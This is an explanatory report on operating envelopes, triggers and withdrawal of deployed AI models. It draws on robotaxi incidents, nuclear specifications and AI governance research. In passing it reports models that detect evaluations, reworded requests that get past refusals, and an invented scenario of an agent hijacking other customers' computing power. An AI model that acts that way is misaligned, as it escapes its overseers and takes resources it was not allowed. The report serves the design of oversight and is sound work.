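# Operating envelopes and withdrawal triggers for deployed AI models

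## What is an operating envelope, and what counts as withdrawing a model?

An operating envelope is the written set of uses, conditions, behaviours and safeguard performance within which an organisation approves an AI model to run. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or adding a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests. The organisation can also write down triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require a stated response when they occur. The response is often withdrawal, which means taking the model out of service for some or all users, temporarily or permanently. Makers of automated vehicles define a similar envelope, called an operational design domain. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), an account of an automotive engineering congress, illustrates it with road classes, weather, speeds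 and traffic.

Suppose a company sells software for running clinical research and adds a chat assistant to answer questions about configuring it. A user asks the assistant which treatment a patient should get, and it answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses nearly this example and points out that such an answer could breach regulatory limits or professional norms even if it is medically correct. The general-purpose chat model was answering an ordinary question, not responding to an attack.

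This is common. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, set up each of 20 language models as 21 single-purpose assistants and asked them questions outside their purpose. Qwen-3 (235B), one of the two best performers, refused 99.3% of these questions when they were asked plainly, but only 28.7% when they were reworded to look like part of the assistant's job. Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 69.7% and 4.2%, respectively. Newer models may well do better, but a company that tested either of these with a few plain medical questions before launch could have been satisfied with the results.

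Lei and colleagues gave each assistant a profile: its role, what it may do, what it must refuse, and a safe reply for everything else. That is about half of the envelope the company should have written, because it doesn't specify what the company does when the model fails to comply. The other half might read like this (the figures are invented). The assistant helps research staff with configuration only, in English. It refuses at least 98% of the medical questions in a weekly sample, which includes disguised ones. If the rate drops below 95%, or if the assistant recommends a treatment for a real patient even once, the product owner turns off free-text answers that day and users get links to the manual instead. Each of these numbers is open to dispute, and objections should be raised before launch.

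Triggers can fail in two ways. A false trigger fires when the system is within its envelope, for example because that week's sample contained a batch of garbled questions, or when the harm is too small to justify the response. A missed violation is a departure from the envelope that no trigger catches, such as an assistant giving medical advice in Spanish while the company samples only English conversations.

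Many departures from the envelope result from drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour, or the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The inputs change when a hospital starts using the assistant on its wards and nurses ask different things. The behaviour changes when the vendor updates the model and it becomes more talkative. The relation between inputs and correct outputs changes when the software's menus move, so that an answer that was right in March sends people to the wrong screen in June.

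*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines the envelope mathematically. It treats drift, scarcity of data, contamination and degraded resources as coordinates of a space of operating conditions, Ω, in which a running system occupies one point at any moment. For a model *f* and a tool *E* that explains its outputs, the envelope is a region C(*f*, *E*) ⊆ Ω where both the reliability of the predictions and the faithfulness of the explanations are guaranteed. Beyond the boundary of the largest such region, at least one guarantee fails. Drift moves the point, and a violation occurs when the point crosses the boundary. A system can therefore drift far without leaving the envelope. It can also be outside without drifting, like an assistant that gave medical advice from its first day. For chat assistants, the concept is easier to apply than the measurement,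 since it is hard to quantify how medical a question is.

### Usage policies, capability thresholds and launch tests

AI companies already produce several things that resemble an envelope and do a different job.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do and penalizes customers who break it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Anthropic's policy escalates from throttling access to suspending it to terminating it. In the clinical software case, the user broke no rule by asking a question, but the assistant's answer was out of bounds. Banning the user would not change the assistant.

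A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, such as how much it could help with a cyberattack, regardless of how people actually use it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that route requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products fall in the same class under a capability threshold because they share an underlying model, but their operating envelopes differ in who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. Capability still affects where an envelope's limits should be set. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) would require an operator whose safeguards are no longer adequate for the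 model's capabilities to either upgrade them or narrow the envelope to what they can cover.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, explain why passing a launch test is weaker evidence than it seems: the tests mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect an evaluation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that looked good in pre-launch tests. Those tests did not measure flattery, and the company began withdrawing the update within days of launch. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes treating approval as a continuing state rather than the result of a one-time test. The approver could revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence proved wrong, or if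 the system changed beyond its approved scope.

### The deployed system is what the organisation approves

That last ground for revocation depends on what "the system" includes. It should cover everything deployed: the model, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), settings, safety classifiers, tools and surrounding software. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and user workflows shape behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess a model's safety without considering them.

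The off-topic tests support this. Lei and colleagues found that a prompting technique that directs the model back to its system prompt improved Llama-3.3 (70B) by 41% without changing the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Deleting a little text can presumably undo a gain that large. An engineer who trims the clinical assistant's prompt to save money may therefore move the assistant outside its envelope without changing the model.

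Settings matter too, including ones that look purely commercial, such as rate limits. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company that raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Autonomous agents built on the model, which used to hit the limit and stall several minutes into each hour, can now run without a break. Start-ups sell these agents widely, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

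Many applications run on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues note that the vendor may update it without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. An approval record should therefore name the version of every component and state which changes reopen the approval. Product teams would not tolerate a committee review of every small edit to a prompt for long. A workable rule might be to rerun the envelope's own tests after any change, and to require fresh approval only when the results differ or when the change adds a new tool, use or group of users.

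### Degrees of withdrawal

Most responses to a violation are much milder than switching the model off. O'Brien and colleagues sort them into restrictions on users, frequency of access, features and uses, with shutdown as the most severe option. The main options are listed below in order of how much service people lose.

| Step | What the operator does | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Edits the system prompt, a filter or a setting | Often nothing they notice |
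| Block a function | Turns off one feature, such as web browsing or fine-tuning | That feature |
| Reroute | Sends some requests to a fallback model | Some quality on those requests |
| Limit access | Keeps the model for approved users only | The model, for everyone else |
| Roll back | Replaces the deployed version with an earlier one | Whatever the newer version did better |
| Suspend | Takes the model out of service until it meets stated conditions | The model, for a time |
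| Retire | Removes the model for good | The model |

A fallback model is the model or process that takes over when an operator withdraws a model. It can be ordinary software or human staff, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest for safety-critical customers. Rerouting requests to a fallback can also be a permanent arrangement, as it has been for Fable 5 since launch. Anthropic reported that on average fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. According to its help pages, the checks that trigger a switch cover everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as what the user types.

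The order in the table is rough, because losing one function can hurt a customer who built a product on it far more than a rollback would. A rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault, and where the operator cannot tell, O'Brien and colleagues would withdraw earlier versions as well. Suspension is rarer, though Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 before restoring them. Retirement is mostly routine. Ansari notes that OpenAI announces it in advance by email and on a public page, and finds that four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already document at least some of the mechanisms for throttling, suspending and retiring models.

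### Released weights

All of these steps assume that somebody controls access to the running model. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone with the file can copy and run it. Taking down the download page doesn't remove those copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". The developer also can't see violations, since, as Ansari points out, there is nothing to monitor when a model runs on a private machine with no network supervisor. Refusals trained into the weights are weak protection, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Filters outside the model work only if a host keeps them running. A closed model has the same problems if its weights are stolen or leaked.

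The limit applies to the developer. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can still patch, restrict or switch off its own system, and unlike a hospital that rents a closed model, it doesn't risk a vendor changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues observe that most large deployments run on cloud companies' machines, so those companies could shut down a harmful deployment even when the model is open. They could not shut down a copy running on someone's laptop. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to exercise most of its caution when deciding whether to release it.

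### Why fix the criteria beforehand?

An organisation that waits for trouble before deciding when to withdraw a model will have several reasons to decide badly. Withdrawing the model breaks customers' applications and may send those customers to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that less careful firms would pick up the business. Withdrawal also gets harder as more people depend on the model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. The people who must decide may also be reluctant to withdraw a model they spent months launching, and early evidence of a fault is usually ambiguous enough to be mistaken for a minor launch problem.

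Operators also have little time to act when a system fails. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, which is too little time to negotiate a contract clause that permits interruption or to arrange a fallback for an emergency service. NIST's suggested actions, as listed on myctrl.tools, include setting and regularly reviewing specific criteria for deactivating generative AI systems. Practice seems to lag behind this advice, since one participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on called it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

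The main worry about fixing criteria in advance is that a list of triggers covers only the failures its authors thought of. Worse, a manager who wants to keep the model running can use the list as an excuse, since no trigger has fired. O'Brien and colleagues would keep a manual route for cases where somebody sees a problem but no threshold has been met. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to stop production.

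Triggers can also be based on symptoms, which requires less foresight. In another invented scenario, a model working on an antiviral drug hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. The company has no trigger for that, but it does have an automatic limit of 3% on responses that users mark as unsatisfactory. When complaints reach that limit, access closes for all but essential customers. By 5 a.m., with the chief executive asleep, the head of the security team orders a full shutdown, as the written plan authorizes. The scenario is not evidence that real triggers would work so well, and even in the scenario the alarm comes late. People see only about a tenth of the bad responses, so complaints don't reach 3% until about 30% of responses are bad. A limit on complaints would also miss failures that users like and therefore don't report.

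## How does autonomous driving define and enforce its operating limits?

Self-driving cars are the closest well-documented precedent for an operating envelope. Engineers have standard terms for the limits within which a car may drive itself, and regulators publish a good deal about what happens when something goes wrong. SAE International, an engineering association, maintains these terms in a document called J3016. *ODD-diLLMma* (Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum) quotes its definition of the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

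J3016 also ranks automation by level. At level 2, the software steers and brakes while a person supervises. At level 3, it drives by itself inside its domain, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no one ready to take over inside its domain, and at level 5, the domain is unlimited. Robotaxis such as Waymo's are level 4. According to SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the levels describe the role designers intend for a system, not necessarily how well it performs that role.

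### Writing the domain down

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place: zones, junctions, temporary structures, and the road's type, shape, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. An operational design domain (ODD) can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another, and its boundaries should be objective.

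Many descriptions fall short of that. The example in *operational design domain*, an entry in a technical vocabulary, permits driving on freeways in "low-speed traffic, under fair weather conditions". Two engineers could disagree about both parts. A small robotaxi service might write something more like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
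| Area | Mapped public streets in one city | All other streets, car parks and private drives |
| Road type | Paved streets with a speed limit up to 40 mph | Freeways and their ramps |
| Roadworks | Lane shifts already on the map | Any other closed or coned-off lane |
| Rain | Up to 8 mm per hour | Above 8 mm per hour |
| Standing water | Up to 5 cm deep | Deeper than 5 cm |
| Visibility | At least 150 m | Below 150 m |
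| Light | Daylight, or night on lit streets | Night on unlit streets |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 35 mph, or 25 mph if rain exceeds 2 mm per hour | Anything faster |
| Data connection | Link to remote staff working | Link down for more than 10 seconds |

The operator has to measure something for every row. Rain is fairly easy to measure, but a moving car can't readily measure the depth of the water ahead of it. The operator would need a substitute, such as keeping its cars off streets that have flooded before whenever forecasters expect heavy rain.

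No such table will be complete, and ISO acknowledges that a practical operational design domain (ODD) never covers everything in the target operational domain, the place where the vehicle will run. The conditions around the vehicle at a given moment are its current operational domain. This corresponds to the moving point in the mathematical definition of an envelope, and the car has to detect when those conditions approach the limits of its ODD.

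### Why vague domains are hard to check

Public descriptions of real driving systems often name limits without defining them precisely. Hildebrandt and colleagues read the descriptions of 10 systems from comma.ai, GMC and Tesla. GMC rules out rain for Super Cruise, while comma.ai rules out only heavy rain. Tesla rules out "heavy rain" for most of its features but "rain" for Full Self-Driving (Beta). An outsider can't tell whether GMC's rain is the same as comma.ai's heavy rain. Several descriptions also exclude "sharp" curves without giving a figure, although curvature is easy to measure. The companies may have stricter definitions internally, but outsiders can't check a car against them.

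The researchers then tried to apply one of these descriptions by splitting the stated limits of openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driving software, into 11 dimensions, such as intersections, poor visibility and sharp curves. Their images came from about 85 hours of video in three collections, two of comma.ai's own driving video and one of unrelated dashcam footage. They fed each image to three versions of openpilot. They counted an image as a failure if any two versions disagreed about the steering angle by more than 45 degrees, and as a pass if all three agreed to within one degree. They randomly drew 250 failures and 250 passes from each collection and judged all 1,500 images by hand.

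The people classifying the images disagreed about which ones fell inside the domain, so they met, wrote extra rules and went through every image again. Even then, they counted a picture of a hiking trail as inside it because the domain's description did not exclude hiking trails.

Of the sampled images from comma.ai's two collections, 46.4% and 42.4% fell outside openpilot's domain. Those shares probably overstate the problem, because half of the images in each sample were failures, which are much rarer than passes in the full footage. It is more worrying that 30.8% and 26.4% of the failures fell inside the domain, where the software should have worked. Some of these may be faults in an old version that a newer one had already fixed.

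People can't check images by hand fast enough for a fleet, so the researchers also used language models. They turned each dimension into a yes-or-no question and counted an image as inside the domain only if it passed all 11. With tuned prompts, the open model Vicuna answered 94.2% of individual questions correctly, but only 56.1% of the images it placed inside the domain belonged there. Small errors compound across questions. If errors were independent, a model with 94.2% accuracy on each question would answer all 11 correctly for only 0.942¹¹ ≈ 52% of images.

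OpenAI's GPT-4V was more cautious. 73.9% of the images it placed inside the domain belonged there, but it found only 294 of the 739 images that were inside. It was still useful for triage. On one collection, a developer who reviewed only the 10% of failures that GPT-4V flagged would have found 24.7% of the failures inside the domain, about two and a half times as many as in a random sample of the same size. Both models date from 2023, and current ones should interpret images better, but they still couldn't determine whether a curve counts as "sharp" if the manufacturer hasn't defined the term.

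### What one car does at the boundary

Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to narrow the conditions.

Suppose the rain gets heavier while the invented robotaxi is carrying a passenger. The car first has to detect the change. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* lists what a car can use, including weather data, its own sensors, the quality of lane markings, the certainty of its position estimate, and diagnostics of its parts. The car also needs a margin, because if it reacts only at the limit of 8 mm per hour, it will still be in traffic when the rain passes that limit. It might start looking for a place to stop when the rain reaches 6 mm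 per hour. ISO 34503 sets no monitoring requirements, so the manufacturer has to choose the margin.

SAE International's *J3016* (2016) defines the fallback as what a user or system does after a relevant failure or on leaving the operational design domain, which is either to continue driving or to reach a minimal risk condition. At level 2, the driver resumes full control. At level 3, the system prompts the person to take over and needs a way of reducing the risk if they don't respond. At level 4, the system must perform the fallback without a driver. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions, so a system that drives well inside its domain may still handle the fallback badly.

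A minimal risk condition is a state that lowers the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. For a robotaxi, it usually means being stopped out of traffic. The remaining risk may still be high. For example, a car that loses its sensors on a freeway may have no better option than to stop in its lane. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, and a manufacturer that relies on it should specify which kinds of stop are acceptable in which places.

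The hypothetical robotaxi pulls into a side street and waits. It might set off again once the rain has stayed below 5 mm per hour for 15 minutes. Setting the return limit lower than the exit limit keeps the car from repeatedly stopping and starting when the rain hovers around 8 mm per hour.

### From one car to the fleet

Withdrawing a fleet is a response to evidence that the plan for operating the cars is wrong, unlike parking a car because of rain, which is part of the plan. Since the cars all run much the same software, a fault in one is probably in all of them, including those that haven't yet encountered the conditions that expose it. The car's own monitoring may also miss the fault. If the software doesn't recognise a closed lane, it won't detect that the car has left its domain by driving into one. Somebody therefore has to review events across the fleet.

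UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, calls for the developer to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Safety performance indicators then test the argument in service. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case.

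Suppose the safety case for the robotaxi relies on the claim that a car meets unmapped roadworks at most once in 10,000 miles (another invented figure). The matching indicator counts these encounters. If cars meet unmapped roadworks three times as often, the claim is false, even if every car handles them perfectly and nobody is hurt. The safety case then no longer justifies the operator's belief that the cars are safe, and the operator must revise the argument, change the cars or narrow the domain. An ordinary business measure, such as the share of trips completed on time, could stay high throughout and fail to reveal the problem.

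Tracking indicators catches problems earlier than counting crashes, which are rare. But like any list of triggers, a list of indicators covers only what somebody wrote down, and an indicator becomes a trigger only when the operator commits to a response.

### Cruise, 2023

California suspended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it worsened her injuries, and staying still would have been safer.

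On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, with immediate effect. Its main grounds were that the vehicles weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials video that ended at the first stop, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The company could still test with a safety driver on board, and the order set no end date for the suspension.

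Cruise halted driverless operations in the rest of the country two days later. In November it recalled the crash-response software in 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. It resumed driving in a few other cities in 2024 with people at the wheel. In November 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, and Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public.

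The software update was ready within weeks, so the technical fault can't fully explain this. Regulators rely heavily on an operator's own reports when deciding whether to let its fleet return, and Cruise had damaged its credibility.

### Waymo's recalls, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, a safety recall is a legal step in which a manufacturer notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a defect and its remedy. A recall doesn't necessarily take any vehicle off the road. When the remedy is a software update and the manufacturer owns every car, as Waymo does, the repair may be finished before the recall starts.

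This happened with school buses. Other drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car waiting for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September.

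Michigan Public (2025) reported that an Atlanta television station had shown a Waymo car driving around a school bus, that NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, and that the school district in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated the rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an update outside the normal release schedule, and it reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 2 December, two weeks after the repair was complete. The recall filing covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It mentions no pause in service during the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the repair.

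The repair may not have worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into it covering 2,895 vehicles because, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the update was complete. This doesn't prove that the incident rate stayed the same, since the period after the update is several times longer than the period before it, but it does make completing an update poor evidence that the problem is fixed.

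Waymo responded much faster to flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The system detected water that might be impassable, slowed, and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the company narrowed the "approved scope of operation" of its whole driverless fleet of 3,791 vehicles that same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio, TTNews reported, while cars elsewhere kept running under the narrower limits. Waymo filed the restriction as an interim remedy while it worked on a final one.

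Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Better information about planned closures would not have been enough to fix either fault.

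The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo began updating its 3,871 affected cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and finished the updates on 29 June. The new software recognised roadworks better, weighed them more heavily against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in a work zone. The filing doesn't include any test that the cars had to pass before returning.

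By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic. On 11 November the DMV amended Waymo's permit to ban freeway driving (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept serving ordinary streets.

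The DMV justified the ban by citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department noted that these entries came after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents, and it will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. In June, Waymo judged for itself whether it was ready to return, but in California the regulator now makes that judgement. Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November, and Rivers reported that at the end of the month the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

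None of the three recall reports mentions a threshold number of incidents that would have automatically restricted the cars. Committees decided whether to restrict them. They acted within a day when several cars failed together in April and May, but they did not halt the cars nationwide after the eight incidents spread over more than five weeks in the autumn. Scattered incidents are easier to tolerate than a cluster. If a monthly limit on incidents had been set in June, when freeway service resumed, it might have stopped the cars before the DMV did.

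### What a domain leaves out

A school bus on a dry residential street in daylight is an ordinary part of a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD), so the robotaxis that passed one with its stop arm out behaved wrongly within their operating limits. So did the Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, and openpilot has also failed inside its stated limits. ISO uses the ODD to describe the conditions a system can operate in, and leaves the vehicle's desired behaviour to the test scenarios that engineers build from the ODD.

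An operating envelope therefore covers behaviour as well as conditions. A behavioural limit might require the car on the flooded road to stop before water it may not be able to cross, and the car at the school bus to stay stopped until the stop arm is back in. Such rules can be hard to write for situations that depend on other people's intentions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes Waymo's other recall of November 2026, which followed a collision where a rule to obey the police officer would not have been enough. The car obeyed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

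Domain limits are still useful when the fault is in the car's behaviour, because an operator can often impose them long before it has a fix. Waymo imposed limits for floods in a day, and it could have done something similar for school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported a request that the company halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo would have lost some rides for a few hours a day. An operator could write such a rule before launch. For example, if cars in the fleet pass a stopped school bus twice in one week, the whole fleet would stay off the streets around schools at those hours until a corrected version has passed tests with real buses.

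## Can an envelope be written for a general-purpose model?

A company that deploys a language model can't list its permitted operating conditions the way a robotaxi company can list the roads, speeds and weather its cars may drive in, because the model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages that are 20 fragments long, too many for anyone to sort into permitted and forbidden ones.

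Roads also vary endlessly, but many road conditions can be measured on a scale. A car that can handle 6 mm and 8 mm of rain per hour will almost certainly handle 7 mm, so a few tests cover a whole range. The wording of a request has no such scale, and Lei and colleagues found that rewording a request can get it past a model's refusals even though it still asks for the same thing.

Some of what makes a request acceptable isn't in the text, so a system can't always detect it the way a car can detect rain. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model to rewrite a passage. A guard, a separate component that checks the model and can overrule it, may be unable to tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving an essay or a student hiding plagiarism.

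### One assessment for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gave up on assessing a general-purpose model as a whole. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no certificate for vehicles in general. Khlaaf would likewise have organisations assess each intended use of a model separately, and describe that use with an AI operational design domain (ODD). It has five categories:

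- the application, such as finance or human health
- the people involved, including those who use the model, supervise it or supply its data, and those it makes judgements about
- the vector, which is the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability
- assets, such as data, computing power and money

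Assessors take one use, work through the categories in combination, and record each hazard with its severity and frequency. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on images that underrepresent some groups is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" and "probable". The developer makes changes and rates the hazard again, repeating until the remaining risk is acceptable.

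This makes the task finite, because assessors list what could go wrong when certain people use the model for a certain purpose, rather than listing texts. They can also record harms from a system that works as intended, which Khlaaf considers central to safety. For example, a coding agent that correctly follows a careless request can expose customer data.

But an operator needs more than the list of hazards that the assessment produces to run a system. The category "human health" has no defined limit that a monitor could check, and no category comes with a required response. The frequency ratings are also rough. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to future work, because a model's designers determine how it learns but not what it learns.

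### Guards for small parts of the domain

Bloomfield and Rushby assume that engineers can't understand a learned system well enough to vouch for it, so they would surround it with simpler components that engineers can vouch for. Nuclear plants are built on this principle. One system runs the plant efficiently, a second keeps it inside a safe range, and a third shuts it down if the other two fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard, and the second system keeps shutdowns infrequent.

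A self-driving car could have a conventional emergency brake as its last guard, but a single crude guard may brake too often or too late. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several guards, each designed for a "micro-ODD", a small part of the operating domain. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it might be cameras that cover more of the road ahead and limit the car's speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard. The detector must also be reliable, but its task is much simpler than driving.

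Micro-ODDs were proposed for cars and other physical systems, but the idea could also work for an AI agent that acts through software tools. When a coding agent edits a help page, it needs little guarding. When it edits code, a guard can compile the code and run tests. When it tries to delete a database table, an ordinary program can recognise the command and hold it for human approval. The program doesn't have to interpret the conversation that led to the command, so an attacker can't get past it with clever wording.

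Conversation is harder to divide up. A detector that separates medical advice from general health information would probably have to be another language model, which users could mislead in much the same way as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general constraints built into guards for general-purpose tools "cannot provide automated protection nor assurance". They use "assurance" to mean a justified claim that failures stay below some rate, such as one in a million uses. A filter that blocks 97% of dangerous requests falls far short of that standard, though it may still be well worth having.

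They are more hopeful about systems with a specific function, because developers can foresee many hazards from the function and the setting. A medical assistant doesn't need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its developer can block them outright.

### A required response outside the profile

Neither proposal states what an operator must do when a model leaves its envelope, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does. It applies hazard analysis to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents, and derives requirements from each hazard.

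The company must define a "validated operational profile" for the agent and enforce its boundaries. If the agent works on a problem outside the profile, the system must detect this and either halt the task or switch to a degraded mode with closer oversight until someone reassigns the task or validates the profile for it. If harm has already followed, the company must quarantine everything the agent produced outside the profile, redo or check the work, and revise the boundary. If the agent acts faster than its overseers can intervene, the system must slow it down or hold back its outputs. Public documents suggest that human review happens around 30 minutes after an interaction ends, which is enough time for an agent to do a great deal.

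These requirements assume that the company already has a description of the profile that a person or a program can check tasks against. Writing that description is the difficult part, and the paper doesn't supply one. The paper does show that the published frameworks it analysed name someone who can widen a deployment, by authorising temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who can narrow one. AI companies may well have such a person and not say so publicly. A deployer writing its own envelope should name who can narrow the deployment.

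### Limits with deadlines: nuclear technical specifications

Nuclear regulators have required written envelopes for decades. Every US reactor licence includes technical specifications, which set the limits for running the plant. Engineers derive these limits from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an analysis that uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch leads to an operating limit of the same value.

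The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) distinguishes several kinds of provision. The parallels in the last column are only rough.

| Provision | What it sets | Required response | Parallel for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Bounds that protect the barriers against a radioactive release | Shut down, and restart only with the regulator's authorisation | The agent must never alter live payment data |
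| Limiting safety system setting | The point at which automatic protection acts, before the plant reaches a safety limit | If the protection doesn't work, take appropriate action, which may include shutting down | A gateway blocks any command aimed at live payment data |
| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest equipment performance that safe operation requires | Shut down or take a permitted remedial action | The command filter must catch nearly all test commands |
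| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibrations and inspections | Carry them out on schedule | Staff test the filter every week |

The regulation leaves the deadlines to each plant's specifications. The NRC's standard version for Westinghouse reactors gives operators eight hours to bring the air temperature back within its limit if the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, gets too hot. If they fail, they have six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby and 36 hours to reach cold shutdown. The standard version suggests a limit of 120°F and a check every 24 hours, but plants can use their own values. The NRC explains elsewhere that shutdown deadlines run to hours so that operators can shut down in an orderly way without straining the plant.

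The deadline also depends on how much protection is left. In one common design, the containment has two independent sets of cooling sprays. Operators have 72 hours to repair one failed set, but must begin the default shutdown if both fail.

That default applies whenever operators break a limit and either the specifications list no response or the operators don't complete the listed response in time. They must start acting within one hour, reach hot standby within seven, and reach cold shutdown within 37, and no one has to show first that the situation is serious enough.

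A missed check normally counts as a failed one. The specifications allow some slack so that a late inspection doesn't shut down a healthy plant. Operators may extend the interval between checks by 25%, and if they discover that they missed a check, they get at least 24 hours to carry it out, provided they have good reason to expect the equipment to pass. But according to a draft by TSTF, the industry's task force on technical specifications, operators must enter the default shutdown immediately if all the required leak detectors stop working, even without any sign of a leak.

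Another rule requires the core's measured reactivity, which describes how readily the chain reaction grows, to stay within ±1% Δk/k (the usual unit) of the value engineers predicted. If it doesn't, they have seven days to re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis, decide whether the reactor can keep running, and set any restrictions it needs. This applies even if the reactor is in no immediate danger, because the safety analysis depends on the engineers' predictions and one of them was wrong.

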